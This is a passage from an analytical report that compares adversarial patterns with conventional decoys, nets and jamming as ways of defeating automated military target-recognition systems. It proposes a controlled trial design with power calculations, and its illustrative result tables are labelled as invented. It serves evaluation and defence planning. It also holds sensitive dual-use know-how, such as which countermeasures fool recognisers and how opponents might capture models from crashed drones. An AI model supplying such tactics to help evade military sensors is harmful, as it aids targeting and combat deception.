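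A distinctive pattern can also become a target signature. 24sata notes that a drone could be trained to search for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Computed patches have the same problem. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten digitally added ten published patches to satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches. It scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. This is strong evidence that software can find patches it was trained on, but Van Etten did not test new patches or ones designed to be inconspicuous.

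### The case for each side

One reason to think conventional countermeasures are the greater threat is that they are already in use. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that unarmed decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms launched at Ukraine. Each decoy has a radar signature close to that of an armed drone and costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Russian troops were also placing mannequins in fake firing positions beside roads, but that there is no reliable data on whether the mannequins work.

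None of this shows that decoys fool recognition software in particular. Maurin fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has relevant experience and a reason to favour them, but even he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects that a system trained on confirmed examples will label a known fake as fake.

Some conventional measures have a more fundamental advantage because they remove information. Retraining can teach a network that a striped truck is a truck, because the truck's shape is still in the image, but it can't restore an echo lost in noise or heat that never reached the camera. Jamming and good concealment can also hide a target from people, so an opponent who has them gains little from a pattern that fools only software.

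The main argument that computed countermeasures are the greater threat is that they might make the same materials more effective. In the SAR simulations by Lemeire and colleagues, four reflectors in computed positions fooled the network about nine times as often as four in random positions. A computed change can also be hard to notice, as RAND's speech test showed, and might not draw operators' attention as stripes do. Opponents may also find it easier to obtain a model as more weapons carry one, for example by recovering the software from a small attack drone that crashed without exploding.

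These are good reasons to expect the computed threat to grow, but each depends on something that physical tests have not yet shown. The SAR result comes from a simulator, the speech attack was too fragile for a noisy radio link, and the Jeep patches failed above 100 feet even though their designers had complete knowledge of the detectors. A planner who can test only one kind of countermeasure should therefore start with the conventional ones. Computed ones could come first for a weapon that attacks without a human check and whose software the opponent may already have captured.

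### A trial that could decide

A fair test would run the same recogniser on the same scenes under four conditions, each ruling out a different explanation for a missed vehicle.

| Condition | Why the trial needs it |
|---|---|
| No countermeasure | Shows how often the recogniser misses an untreated vehicle |
| Conventional countermeasure | Shows what an opponent can achieve without computing |
| Computed pattern | Shows what computing can achieve |
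| Random pattern of equal size | Shows whether the computing matters, or whether any bold pattern would do |

The random pattern should match the computed one in size, colours and contrast. The conventional measure should be the best that a trained crew could manage with the same money and time, because almost any computed pattern could beat a badly hung net. Testers should also fix the recogniser's threshold beforehand and include empty scenes. Otherwise a developer could raise the detection rate just by accepting more false alarms.

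The number of trials depends on the size of effect the testers want to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the detection rates under two conditions and p̄ their average. For a 5% two-sided test with 80% power, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does, each condition needs

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

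For a fall from 90% to 70%, the numerator is about 2.46 and the denominator is 0.04, which gives 62 trials per condition.

| Detection rates to tell apart | Independent trials per condition |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 |
| 70% and 50% | 93 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 |
| 70% and 60% | 356 |

So 62 trials per condition, or 248 in all, could show that a net works, but probably not whether a computed pattern that cuts detection to 60% is better than a net that cuts it to 70%. Testers who plan three main comparisons should also use a stricter significance threshold for each, to keep the overall risk of a false finding near 5%. Detecting the fall from 90% to 70% then takes about 83 trials per condition. Using the same scenes for every condition can reduce the number of trials needed, because differences between scenes no longer add noise to the comparison.

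A trial here means one approach to a vehicle at a new place or time. Thousands of video frames from one approach do not count as thousands of trials; the same problem undermined RAND's 3.3-second figure. If testers took ten images per approach and the results within an approach had a correlation of 0.5, they would need 35 approaches (350 images) per condition to match 62 independent trials. Taking many more images of each approach would add little.

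Some invented results show how the four conditions work together.

| No countermeasure | Conventional | Computed | Random | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% | Covering part of the vehicle matters, and computing adds nothing |
| 90% | 70% | 40% | 85% | Computing matters and beats the conventional measure |
| 90% | 40% | 70% | 88% | Computing matters, but the conventional measure is still the larger threat |

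Without the random pattern for comparison, the computed result in the first row would look like a successful attack. RAND's Jeep test and the striped-truck test both lack this control.

Testers should run the computed condition twice, once with complete knowledge of the recogniser and once with only a substitute for it, since most opponents would have only a substitute. They should also vary the distance and record thermal images. Operators should examine the scenes without seeing the software's reports, to show whether a pattern that hides a truck from the recogniser reveals it to a person.

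The trial should then continue for at least one more round. The developer would get a fixed time, such as two weeks, to retrain the recogniser on images from the first round. The teams behind the conventional and computed measures would get the same time and budget to revise them. If the computed pattern recovers its effect after each update while the net does not, the computed threat is more serious than the first round suggests. If the retrained recogniser defeats every new pattern but still can't find vehicles under the net, improving the sensor would help the developer more than improving the recogniser.
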